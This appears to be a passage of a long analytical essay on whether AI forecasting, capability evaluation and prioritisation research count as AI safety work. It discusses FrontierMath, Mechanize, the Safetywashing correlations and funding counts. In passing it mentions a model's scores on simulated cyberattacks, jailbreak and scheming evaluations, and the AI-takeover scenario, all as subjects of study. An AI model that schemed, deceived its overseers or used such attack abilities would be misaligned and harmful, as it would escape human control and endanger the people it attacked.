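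Outsiders can't check all technical results either. Many of the most capable models belong to companies that don't let others examine them and that decide what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances instead of scientific quality. The employee said this also affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. If so, even careful readers of the published papers would get a skewed view of the evidence.

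A defender of technical research can fairly say that these faults lie in how people do the work, and that someone with access to the model could repeat the experiment. Nobody can do that for a probability of extinction. This is a reason to separate catastrophe estimates from other work, including other forecasts, because some forecasting is easier to check than some technical research. An outsider can check METR's public time horizons more easily than an unpublished experiment on a company's private model, and can score a forecast about next year's benchmarks more easily than they can verify a claim that an interpretability method has found a model's true goals.

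A foundation that wanted reliable research could require every applicant to publish their data where possible, say in advance what result would prove them wrong, and pay a critic from outside their circle to look for mistakes. Someone estimating the probability of catastrophe could meet the first and third conditions. She could only partly meet the second, by naming some earlier events that her argument makes more likely. Those events would test her argument much better than they would test her final number.

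## Whether measuring and forecasting AI capabilities lowers risk

An accurate forecast can still do harm. If a careful study convinces investors that AI will soon do most office work, they may pay for the computers that make that happen sooner. People who worry about AI therefore often ask whether a project improves safety more than it speeds up AI, and some use the answer to decide whether the project is safety research at all.

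*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. It offers a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their own paper improves safety more than capabilities, how it might hasten dangerous AI, and whether any safety gain is just a consequence of making AI more capable.

Suppose a dangerous AI system is due in 60 months and the safeguards against it in 66, which leaves people unprotected for six months. If a new benchmark brings the system forward by two months and the safeguards forward by five, the gap shrinks to three months and the benchmark lowers risk. If the safeguards came forward by only one month, the gap would grow to seven months and the benchmark would raise risk. Nobody can observe these numbers, because they depend on what would have happened without the benchmark.

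In practice, authors judge for themselves whether their work improves safety. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a technical paper on how to read and steer a model's internal states, includes a questionnaire in which its authors answer that the work mainly improves transparency and control and leaves the underlying model as it was. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, argues in its own questionnaire that it promotes safety because it urges people to consider safety before they improve capabilities.

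The test does not require a project to work on AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is too simple to demand that all research reduce a risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. Their examples include competitive pressure and how well an organisation's leaders understand their situation. A forecast could improve leaders' understanding but also increase competitive pressure.

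### Targets and warnings

Measuring AI capabilities could fail to lower risk in several ways. A hard benchmark gives developers a target and a way to tell which of their ideas work. According to The Decoder, benchmark results also play a crucial role in attracting attention and investment, even though they can be hard to translate into real-world performance.

Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon could also encourage a race to build it. A government that expects a rival to have it in three years may hurry its own programme, though it might instead see the forecast as a reason to negotiate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people away from that research. This is a reason to fear a race, but it isn't evidence that forecasts start one.

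Measuring AI capabilities could lower risk by giving people time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) argues for sharing information about AI capabilities that people could use for good or harm. This information can alert defenders to ways they could use the capabilities themselves, and give governments better evidence.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for METR to measure its time horizon well. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the model could attack simulated computer networks. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note from the law firm CMS, reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 16 for the next best model. The note then discusses the legal limits that governments place, or could place, on such models.

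Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* checks whether the alarm was justified by looking at serious software flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, which is consistent with AI having become much better at finding flaws. Those figures would give a company good reason to hire more people to fix its software, which is the kind of preparation that measurement is meant to prompt.

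### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI mostly measures and forecasts AI. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, says its mission is to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. He believes people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average.

Sevilla accepts that many of Epoch's projects may advance AI, and he doesn't claim that they improve safety more than they speed up the technology. He says the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for society. It will take on work that speeds AI up or slows it down, provided the main purpose is public understanding. Much of Epoch's work might not count as safety research if projects are judged by their aims, though it could still count if they are judged by their effects and the public understanding does enough good.

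Epoch AI's supporters and clients want different things from its research. Its *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling nearly $48 million since June 2022. Its clients include the European Union's AI Office, which could use Epoch's work to regulate AI, and the investment firm Sequoia, which commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning. Epoch also holds some shares in AI and chip companies because it expects the shares to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most.

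The main dispute about its effects concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%, and Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark on the same day as the o3 announcement.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly, and had asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November.

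Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. A contractor complained about this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a comment and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Sevilla has since written that Epoch told only the contributors who asked, and that this was a mistake.

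The secrecy was a failure of honesty towards the contributors, but whether the benchmark sped up AI depends more on how OpenAI could use the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. A commenter pointed out that this didn't address most of the worry, since a company can improve its systems just by testing them. If its researchers are choosing between ten designs for a small model, they can run the benchmark on all ten and develop the best one. If only Epoch can run it, and only on finished models, the researchers learn how well those models perform but not which design to choose.

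Others thought the harm was small. One asked why another set of problems would matter when OpenAI already had a vast supply to train on. The commenter who had explained the worry about repeated testing thought FrontierMath was probably good, because informing the world outweighed speeding up AI progress somewhat. This commenter cared more about how suddenly AI would advance than about when, and couldn't tell how FrontierMath would affect that.

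The critics seem right that frequent private access helps a developer more than an occasional published score. But nobody in the discussion could say how much faster OpenAI had moved, or who had prepared better, because of the benchmark, so they couldn't compare the two effects as the test requires.

Epoch promised to disclose its sponsors in future, to keep ownership of new benchmarks, and to offer companies equal access, for instance by publishing a benchmark or letting any company pay to use it. Equal access is fairer to OpenAI's competitors, but it does nothing to stop benchmarks from accelerating AI development, and might worsen the problem by giving more companies the same target.

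### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu and three other Epoch employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company's stated goal was the "full automation of all work".

Some critics inferred that Epoch had never been mainly concerned with AI's dangers. Others felt that donors had paid for safety work and got a company that speeds up AI. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Epoch's leaders had clearly communicated safety priorities. As evidence, Habryka cited Sevilla saying three months earlier that he personally took AI risks seriously.

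Sevilla replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that the evidence had made him more sceptical of the risks. He said his staff held a range of views, and that people who disagreed with him still found Epoch's work useful. AI 2027, a scenario written largely as a warning, relied heavily on that work. Sevilla had also written that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner, though he worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands.

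*What is Epoch?*, published seven weeks after Mechanize's launch, pointed out that former Epoch staff had gone on to work on both AI capabilities and AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, an Epoch co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming.

Sevilla's replies support the critics on one point, since an organisation whose director favours faster AI is not a safety organisation in the sense that many of them had assumed. Any critics who took the founding of Mechanize as evidence that Epoch's published research had increased risk had a weaker case, because the later careers of four employees are little evidence of how thousands of readers used a dataset. Even Zvi, who strongly opposed the company, thought its founders' beliefs were enough to explain why they started it, since they expected general AI to be fairly far off and its problems to be easy to solve.

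Someone who has learned to design a hard test of whether AI can do a job can use the same skill to train AI to do that job. A funder who pays for capability measurement is therefore also paying to train people who can make AI more capable, and should probably count that as a downside.

### Should evaluators help AI companies?

In 2026, people discussing Abramovitch's post about forecasting also gave opposing opinions on whether it is good to evaluate models for AI companies.

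One commenter at SecureBio, which also evaluates AI models, thought companies need accurate views of how dangerous their models are. From the outside, AISI's confirmation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability seemed to the commenter to have been critical to Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public yet. The commenter thought the decision had probably reduced near-term risk, set a precedent and slightly slowed the AI race.

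The other commenter thought an early release might have been better in the long run. If criminals had used the model to hack a bank and a government, the public might have become frightened and legislators might have acted to slow AI development. Evaluators who prevent such incidents while models are too weak to threaten humanity might delay the rules needed for stronger models. The commenter said the same could be true of tests for biological risk, but was only about 51% sure of the argument.

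It isn't clear how much AISI's tests affected Anthropic's decision. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) gives a different reason for it. Mythos Preview had found a great many security flaws in other people's software, and only about 1% had been fixed. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies so that they could fix more before anyone else got the model. On this account, the decision depended on knowing what the model could do, but Anthropic could have learned that from its own work.

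AISI says the simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

The argument for letting accidents happen has bigger problems. It depends on an accident serious enough to change policy but not so serious that the harm outweighs the benefit, and nobody can arrange that. It also depends on governments responding well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty responses, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions.

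Still, the commenter was right that people don't always act on knowledge of a danger. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that learning a system is unsafe does little good if nobody can stop its release. Anthropic was able to hold Mythos Preview back and chose to. An evaluator whose client would release the model whatever the tests found would have a much weaker case that its work lowers risk.

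The argument about accidents also applies to most technical safeguards. For example, a filter that stops criminals from using a model would prevent early accidents, so it too might delay regulation. Anyone who rejects evaluations for this reason should have the same doubts about those safeguards.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) is the most direct attempt to apply the test to technical work. It examines which safety benchmarks make it easy to pass off gains in capability as gains in safety.

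They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. To calculate the scores, they put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −100% means one is the exact reverse of the other.

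| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
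| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

The choice of scoring rule can produce this result by itself. Suppose one model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. In the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone, which would be zero for both models in this example,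 had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations show that better models tend to do better on the benchmark, which is a reason to expect developers to make progress on it even without separate safety research. They don't show that research on a capability-linked problem speeds up AI. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency, so the study doesn't cover most interpretability research.

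Later results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on a test of general knowledge. For accuracy on safe records alone, the correlation was 0.16. It had been 0.85 when they had tested just nine models, so results from a few models can be badly misleading.

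*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks. Those meant to measure the same capability tend to rank models similarly, but those meant to measure the same safety property don't. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, since a property like safety may have several parts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety seem to improve only partly together. It also reports that training aimed at safety made agents less vulnerable than would be expected from greater capability alone, so some technical work does improve safety more than ordinary progress would.

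### One test, mixed results for both

The method used in *Safetywashing* can't classify forecasting, because a timeline doesn't give each model a safety score. It can't classify tests of dangerous capabilities very well either. Ren and colleagues included WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Scores on the biology questions had a −87.5% correlation with general capability, but it was negative only because they counted wrong answers as safer. Counting right answers as better would have made it +87.5%. The correlation shows that more capable models have more of this dangerous knowledge, but not whether measuring it lowers risk.

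The broader test of whether a project helps safety more than it speeds up AI applies to measurement and forecasting as well as to technical safety work, but it doesn't separate them. A forecast of when AI could help someone make a pathogen would probably pass if it went to the people who plan vaccine supplies. A benchmark that a developer can run every day to choose between designs might fail. Among technical projects, a better defence against jailbreaks would probably pass, while a method that makes models give answers people prefer might mostly make them better products. Someone who wants to exclude forecasting from AI safety needs a different reason, such as its methods or subject.

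Technical researchers who take the test seriously also need forecasts. Ren and colleagues advise them to leave problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will remain or get worse. To follow that advice, a researcher has to predict what the next models will be able to do.

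## Why the disputed boundary makes priorities hard to discuss

A technical researcher who tries to predict what the next models will do before choosing a problem is already setting priorities. Others in the field make the same kind of choice, so discussing those choices would help. But people who disagree about what AI safety research includes will also disagree about how much of it there is and who is qualified to judge it.

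### How much goes to forecasting?

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch estimated effective altruists' spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. A commenter replied that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and thought that even this figure required counting METR and AI 2027 as forecasting.

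Both estimates could be right, because Abramovitch added up years of grants for forecasting on every subject, while the commenter gave a yearly figure for one part of philanthropy. Someone else in the discussion reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which has since closed, granted $15.9 million in 2025. If so, either a good part of that money had little to do with AI or the commenter's $10 million was too low.

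The commenter thought METR and AI 2027 were promising for different reasons from ordinary forecasting platforms. The commenter also thought Abramovitch's argument would be strongest if directed at AI evaluations, but it wasn't clear whether he meant to include them. Another person mentioned Eli Lifland's view that grantmaking is a form of forecasting. Under that definition, total forecasting spending would include the salaries of every foundation's programme officers.

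Wherever people draw the boundary, they should include the same work when they count costs and benefits. For example, funders might spend $40 million on forecasting platforms that achieve nothing and $10 million on measuring AI, which leads to decisions worth $60 million. A critic could count only the platforms and report that $40 million achieved nothing, while a defender could count only the measurement and report $60 million of benefit from $10 million. Counting both, $50 million produced $60 million of benefit. A forecaster at the Swift Centre asked why AI 2027 didn't count among forecasting's successes, which is a fair question, but anyone who includes its influence in the benefits should also include its funding in the costs.

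The choice of boundary can change percentages even more. In a hypothetical budget of $100 million a year, $50 million goes to technical work, $15 million to capability evaluations, $10 million to forecasting, $5 million to prioritisation and $20 million to governance.

| What counts as the field | Total | Forecasting and prioritisation | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work and evaluations only | $65 million | 0% | 100% |
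| Everything in the budget | $100 million | 15% | 65% |
| Everything, with evaluations counted as forecasting | $100 million | 30% | 50% |

Suppose someone proposes that a tenth of the field's money should go to forecasting and prioritisation. Everyone could support this proposal and still mean different things by it. If everything in the budget counts, funders should cut this work from $15 million to $10 million. If evaluations count as forecasting, they should cut it from $30 million to $10 million. On the technical definition, they should spend $6.5 million on work that isn't part of the field.

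The budget for prioritisation itself is $5 million in every row. That figure is the relevant one for someone who worries that too few people compare projects, because a large forecasting budget might pay only for predictions that nobody uses to compare them.

### Counting people instead of money

The same problem affects a real count of the field's workforce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

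Epoch AI appears in both lists, with five people doing "AI forecasting" in the technical one and 20 doing "forecasting" in the non-technical one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the author's earlier count, listed Epoch as non-technical. METR is under technical work as an evaluations organisation. AI Impacts, known for its work on timelines, is under non-technical research, and the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, is under advocacy. The Forecasting Research Institute is in neither list.

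If only the people labelled as forecasters count, forecasting accounts for 25 of the roughly 1,100 people, or about 2%. Adding AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project brings the total to 33, or 3%. Adding the three organisations labelled as evaluators brings it to 133, or 12%.

None of these labels is unreasonable, and the author wasn't trying to measure forecasting, but the numbers are so small that a single correction matters. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on issues specific to very advanced AI. Removing the rest would cut about 19 people, nearly as many as the list has forecasters. A researcher at another centre pointed out that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics who do the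 same work under another name.

No organisation in either list has "prioritisation" as its category. Some prioritisation still happens, since Open Philanthropy, which has 15 people on the non-technical list, has to choose between projects to make grants. But the missing category raises the question of whose job prioritisation is.

### A question without an owner

A 2020 forum essay, *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, argued that hardly anyone was doing research to compare causes. Its author had run the effective altruism community in London and then worked on policy in the British Parliament. The author had assumed for years that some research institute was doing this work, but read the institutes' published plans and found very little of it.

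The essay gives five kinds of research a score out of ten:

- Investigating and comparing a broad range of possible causes got 5.
- Working out how priorities change with different moral views got 0.
- Advising people who have political power or media influence to spend, instead of money, got 2.
- Finding evidence about economic growth, policy change and other things that are hard to test in randomised trials got 1.
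- Making claims about the long-term future less speculative got 6.

The total is 14 out of 50, or 28%. These are one person's impressions, and the author had read websites without interviewing the organisations.

The essay attributes the gap mostly to incentives. A foundation can do research and then move its own money, and a careers organisation can pass its findings on to its readers. A new research group has neither money nor an audience, so it has to persuade somebody else to act before its work does any good. Funders who might support it have usually chosen a cause already. The essay's example is Rethink Priorities, which mostly studied animal welfare, where the funding was, even though one of its founders had strongly supported practical prioritisation research.

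The author also thought that existing organisations made the gap harder to fill. When several groups do something close to cause prioritisation, funders want to know why they should pay for another one.

Some people who replied thought much more of this research was being done, partly because they counted different things. One regarded AI Impacts' work on AI progress as cause prioritisation and estimated that such work already received a decent share of the resources devoted to the long-term future. Another said that AI Impacts had begun essentially as a cause prioritisation organisation. When it tried to compare AI with other areas, it had far less published research to build on than people comparing global health projects, so it decided to find out first how fast and how suddenly AI would develop.

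A researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggested that good prioritisation research often wouldn't look like a ranking of causes. Researchers might instead build a simple model of the world, divide resources in different ways and see which division works best. Economists do something similar with climate models when they weigh this year's growth against this year's emissions. If the researcher is right, the essay could have overlooked some of the little work that existed.

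Whether cause prioritisation research was missing depended partly on whether a study of AI progress counts as cause prioritisation. AI Impacts had good reasons to start with timelines, but a timeline isn't enough for a funder to decide whether to prefer AI or pandemics. If everyone calls timelines prioritisation, the comparison between causes can look well covered when nobody has done it, which can hurt the people who most want that comparison.

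One commenter, a PhD student, thought there was little research of this kind simply because it was extremely difficult, and warned that hiring more researchers might waste money. The author accepted that it was difficult but pointed out that research on AI strategy was difficult too and had progressed much faster.

Since 2020, more facts have become available for funders to use in such comparisons. Epoch was founded in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute was a little over three years old in 2026, when its head, Josh Rosenberg, said in a reply to Abramovitch that it had completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants. But the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and AI Impacts had only three people in the 2025 count. The forecaster from the Swift Centre complained in 2026 that basically nobody was funding work to help institutions think better. It seems that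 more organisations now produce estimates, but that comparing the options is still mainly left to funders.

### Judges with a stake in the answer

Anyone who knows enough to say whether interpretability deserves more money than forecasting has probably worked on one of them. People in these discussions are often open about having such an interest. Rosenberg and the Swift Centre forecaster disclosed theirs before defending forecasting. The researcher from the Global Priorities Institute agreed with the 2020 essay that there should be more prioritisation research, and added that this view was perhaps predictable from someone who worked there.

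Disclosure helps readers but doesn't give them a neutral judge. The creator of Guesstimate pointed out in another reply that researchers spend years building up expertise, contacts and citations, so they would lose a lot by changing fields. Concluding that their area matters less than they thought would threaten all of this, even if their salaries weren't cut right away.

Holly Elmore accused technical researchers of a similar bias in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She thought many people in the field unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Elmore runs a campaigning organisation, which may incline her to think the field has undervalued campaigning. Both biases are plausible, but neither shows whether technical work or campaigning is the better approach.

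The disputed boundary makes it harder to choose a balanced panel of experts to judge priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers people treat as experts and how those researchers evaluate work. Suppose a government asks a panel of AI safety experts whether to fund more forecasting. If AI safety means only technical work, nobody on the panel does forecasting, and the members may not know what good forecasting looks like. If it includes forecasting, some of them stand to gain from the funding. Asking for "the field's view" doesn't solve this, because the government first has to decide who is in the field.

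### When the answer could shrink the field

Someone who compares AI with pandemics might conclude that the AI safety field should be smaller. If an AI safety fund pays for the comparison and AI is ranked as the higher priority, people outside the field may wonder whether the fund would have published a different answer. If pandemics are ranked higher, the fund may be unable to follow the advice, because its donors gave the money for work on AI.

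A comparison of AI with other priorities can be called AI safety research without assuming that AI will rank first, just as a hospital can pay for an honest study of whether to close its own maternity ward. But the name influences who applies to do the study and who reads it. The 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* were all at least somewhat persuaded that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Although it made sense to ask them how to prevent one, they were a poor group to ask whether AI safety gets too much money.

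Someone from the Happier Lives Institute, which compares ways to improve wellbeing, described a related difficulty in the replies to the 2020 essay. Funders often want a new organisation to have support from established ones, which the commenter called "gatekeepers" for resources. But a group with a truly new view of priorities will want to do work that established organisations consider unimportant, since those organisations would otherwise be doing it themselves. A group can therefore expect less support the more original it is.

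A commenter who had set up the Global Priorities Institute thought this exaggerated the difficulty. Getting money from Open Philanthropy had taken a long time, but the commenter thought that the funder's requests for plans and milestones had improved the project, as had consulting many people early on. This is evidence that an unusual project can get funded, although the commenter already worked for an established organisation, which made it easier.

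Some questions also go unasked because each field starts from its own problem. According to the essay, many people had moved from "programmers should work on making AI safe" to "people who are good at policy should work on AI policy". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone with a talent for policy might do more good working on nuclear weapons or the design of institutions, even if AI is the best problem for programmers. An organisation that advises people on AI policy has little reason to ask whether they would do more good elsewhere, whether or not it counts as an AI safety organisation.

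### Disagreements about facts

Some disagreements that seem to be about the meaning of "AI safety" are really about what AI will do. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, include several examples. Models have changed a great deal since then and the experts may have changed their minds, so the interviews are best read as a record of what they thought at the time.

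The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, defining it as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Seven respondents expected a system not radically different from the language models of the time, and four leaned towards a quite different one. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven emphasised regulation as a way to prevent disaster, and two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Not every topic came up in every interview, so these numbers don't add up to 17 and don't show how common each view was in the field.

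These beliefs led to different research priorities. Evan Hubinger thought that deception was the main danger to test for and that only interpretability could reliably rule it out. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%, so she favoured open-source AI to spread the benefits more widely. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow social rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. She wanted experiments on whether groups of AI systems can learn such rules.

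Someone who shares Hubinger's fears might say that promoting open-source AI isn't safety work, or is even the opposite. Belrose might answer that it addresses the larger danger. They could argue for a long time about the word "safety" without discussing how likely a takeover is compared with permanent inequality. If they agreed about that, much of the argument over the word would probably disappear.

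Many of the experts also complained that it wasn't helpful to ask about the probability of an AI catastrophe. They felt that someone could spend a career refining the number without helping to solve the problem, and that what mattered was that it wasn't zero.

This makes sense for someone who has already decided to work on AI safety and would carry on whether the risk was 5% or 30%. It makes less sense for a funder choosing between AI and pandemics, because knowing that both risks are above zero doesn't tell her which to fund. Nearly all the experts were in the first position. They may have been right that a more precise estimate wouldn't affect their own work, but that doesn't show that nobody needs one.

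A handful of them objected to the interview project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would have an impact. Richard Ngo partly agreed, and said he mostly tried not to make up such theories because better understanding helps in ways that nobody can predict. But he gave Epoch's research as a good example of building understanding, and thought some of Open Philanthropy's reports were too high-level to be reliable. He objected to speculative work, not to forecasting or measurement in general.

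Some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two people could agree on how much an expert survey will improve a government's plans but disagree about whether to call it safety research or political science. Unlike the disagreement between Hubinger and Belrose, this one wouldn't affect whether the survey was worth paying for.

### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the arguments researchers use to mark off what counts as their field. These arguments can affect who gets money and credit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Paul Trowler, who writes about academic disciplines, as saying that people create disciplines through everyday activities. His examples include teaching and conferences, but also funding applications and meetings about how to divide resources.

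If competition explained the dispute over forecasting and prioritisation, people would tend to draw the boundary wherever it helped them. Some of the evidence fits. The 2020 essay's author was considering starting an organisation to fill the gap, and wrote that funders hesitate to support work they think others are doing and that the essay was meant to convince them otherwise. People from the Global Priorities Institute, 80,000 Hours, Convergence and the Happier Lives Institute then replied that their organisations were doing some of this work, so everyone's definition made their own organisation look useful.

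But honest people might have written the same replies, because researchers know more about their own work than about anyone else's. A better test is whether people say things that go against their interests, and several did. Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities accepted that his organisation had mostly compared projects within causes. In its reply, 80,000 Hours sympathised with the idea that the community was underinvesting in research on priorities. Abramovitch, a successful forecaster himself, said he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, yet he wanted funders to stop paying for it. A bold post can also earn its author credit, but sincere disagreement seems the better explanation.

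Competition more convincingly explains the comparisons people choose. Rosenberg compares his institute with think tanks and Abramovitch compares forecasting with malaria nets, and each man's comparison suits his conclusion. But Rosenberg also believes his comparison is right, and his description of how such research helps people is reasonable, so even here self-interest and sincerity are hard to separate.

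The category would be unclear even if nobody had money at stake. One count of the field's workforce lists Epoch twice and omits the Forecasting Research Institute, and it is hard to see who gains from that. The researchers who labelled papers for the Emerging Technology Observatory also disagreed about many of them, though they weren't competing with the papers' authors for grants.

Abramovitch also suggested that forecasting gets funded because it has become part of effective altruist culture, much like living in group houses. He thought people enjoyed it because it resembles a game and lets them be right when others are wrong. If so, people may count forecasting as part of the field simply because their friends forecast. The commenter who gave the $10 million figure agreed that some people got distracted but thought the culture also did some good. In two of the three offices where this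 commenter had spent a lot of time, prediction markets had made people think more like forecasters and affected which projects they chose.

A good explanation of why someone drew a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is wrong. The 2020 essay's claim that hardly anyone was comparing causes may have been true, even though its author had a reason to make it.

### Discussing priorities without settling the label

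People can avoid some of these problems by describing projects instead of fields. A funder could publish what it spends on each project and let readers add up the ones they care about. Readers who disagree about whether evaluations are forecasting would then at least be working from the same accounts. But some projects, such as METR's tests, are useful for both safeguards and forecasts, so splitting their cost between the two would be partly a guess.

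Asking about the next grant instead of the field's overall balance also helps. In the invented budget, forecasting and prioritisation could be 0%, 15% or 30% of the field, but a funder can't tell from any of these figures whether another $1 million should go to a survey or a new evaluation. For that, the funder has to estimate what each project would achieve. The estimates for the survey might be poor, since Rosenberg said he had been disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of think tanks and other research that serves as a public good.

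A funder should at least judge forecasting and technical safety research by the same standard. One commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of tangible results from other kinds of work contained no advances in technical AI safety. If a lack of visible results is a reason to stop funding forecasting, it may be a reason to stop funding some technical work too. A funder who would stop funding only the forecasting should explain why technical research deserves more patience.

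When people argue about whether something is AI safety research, they could try replacing the term with a description of what the research is supposed to do. "Timeline studies aren't safety research" might become "knowing the date wouldn't change any decision that affects safety", which is a factual claim that others can challenge with examples. Or it might become "people who build safeguards shouldn't have to review timeline studies", which is a reasonable point about staffing. This won't settle disagreements about the facts, but people will know which facts to look into.

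When a comparison could go against the field, a funder could say in advance what she would do with each result. The 2020 essay suggested that a large funder might commit, before the work began, to using a new organisation's research. If a foundation with both an AI programme and a biosecurity programme promised to move $5 million to whichever programme an outside team favoured, people would have less reason to suspect that it had asked for a particular answer. The foundation would still have to choose the team, and a fund that can pay only for AI projects couldn't make this promise.

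Sometimes people can't avoid the label. A fund for AI safety has to tell applicants whether they are eligible, and a university has to decide which department will employ someone who studies timelines. The fund can make eligibility clearer by listing the kinds of project it will support, but someone still has to decide whether to include forecasting.
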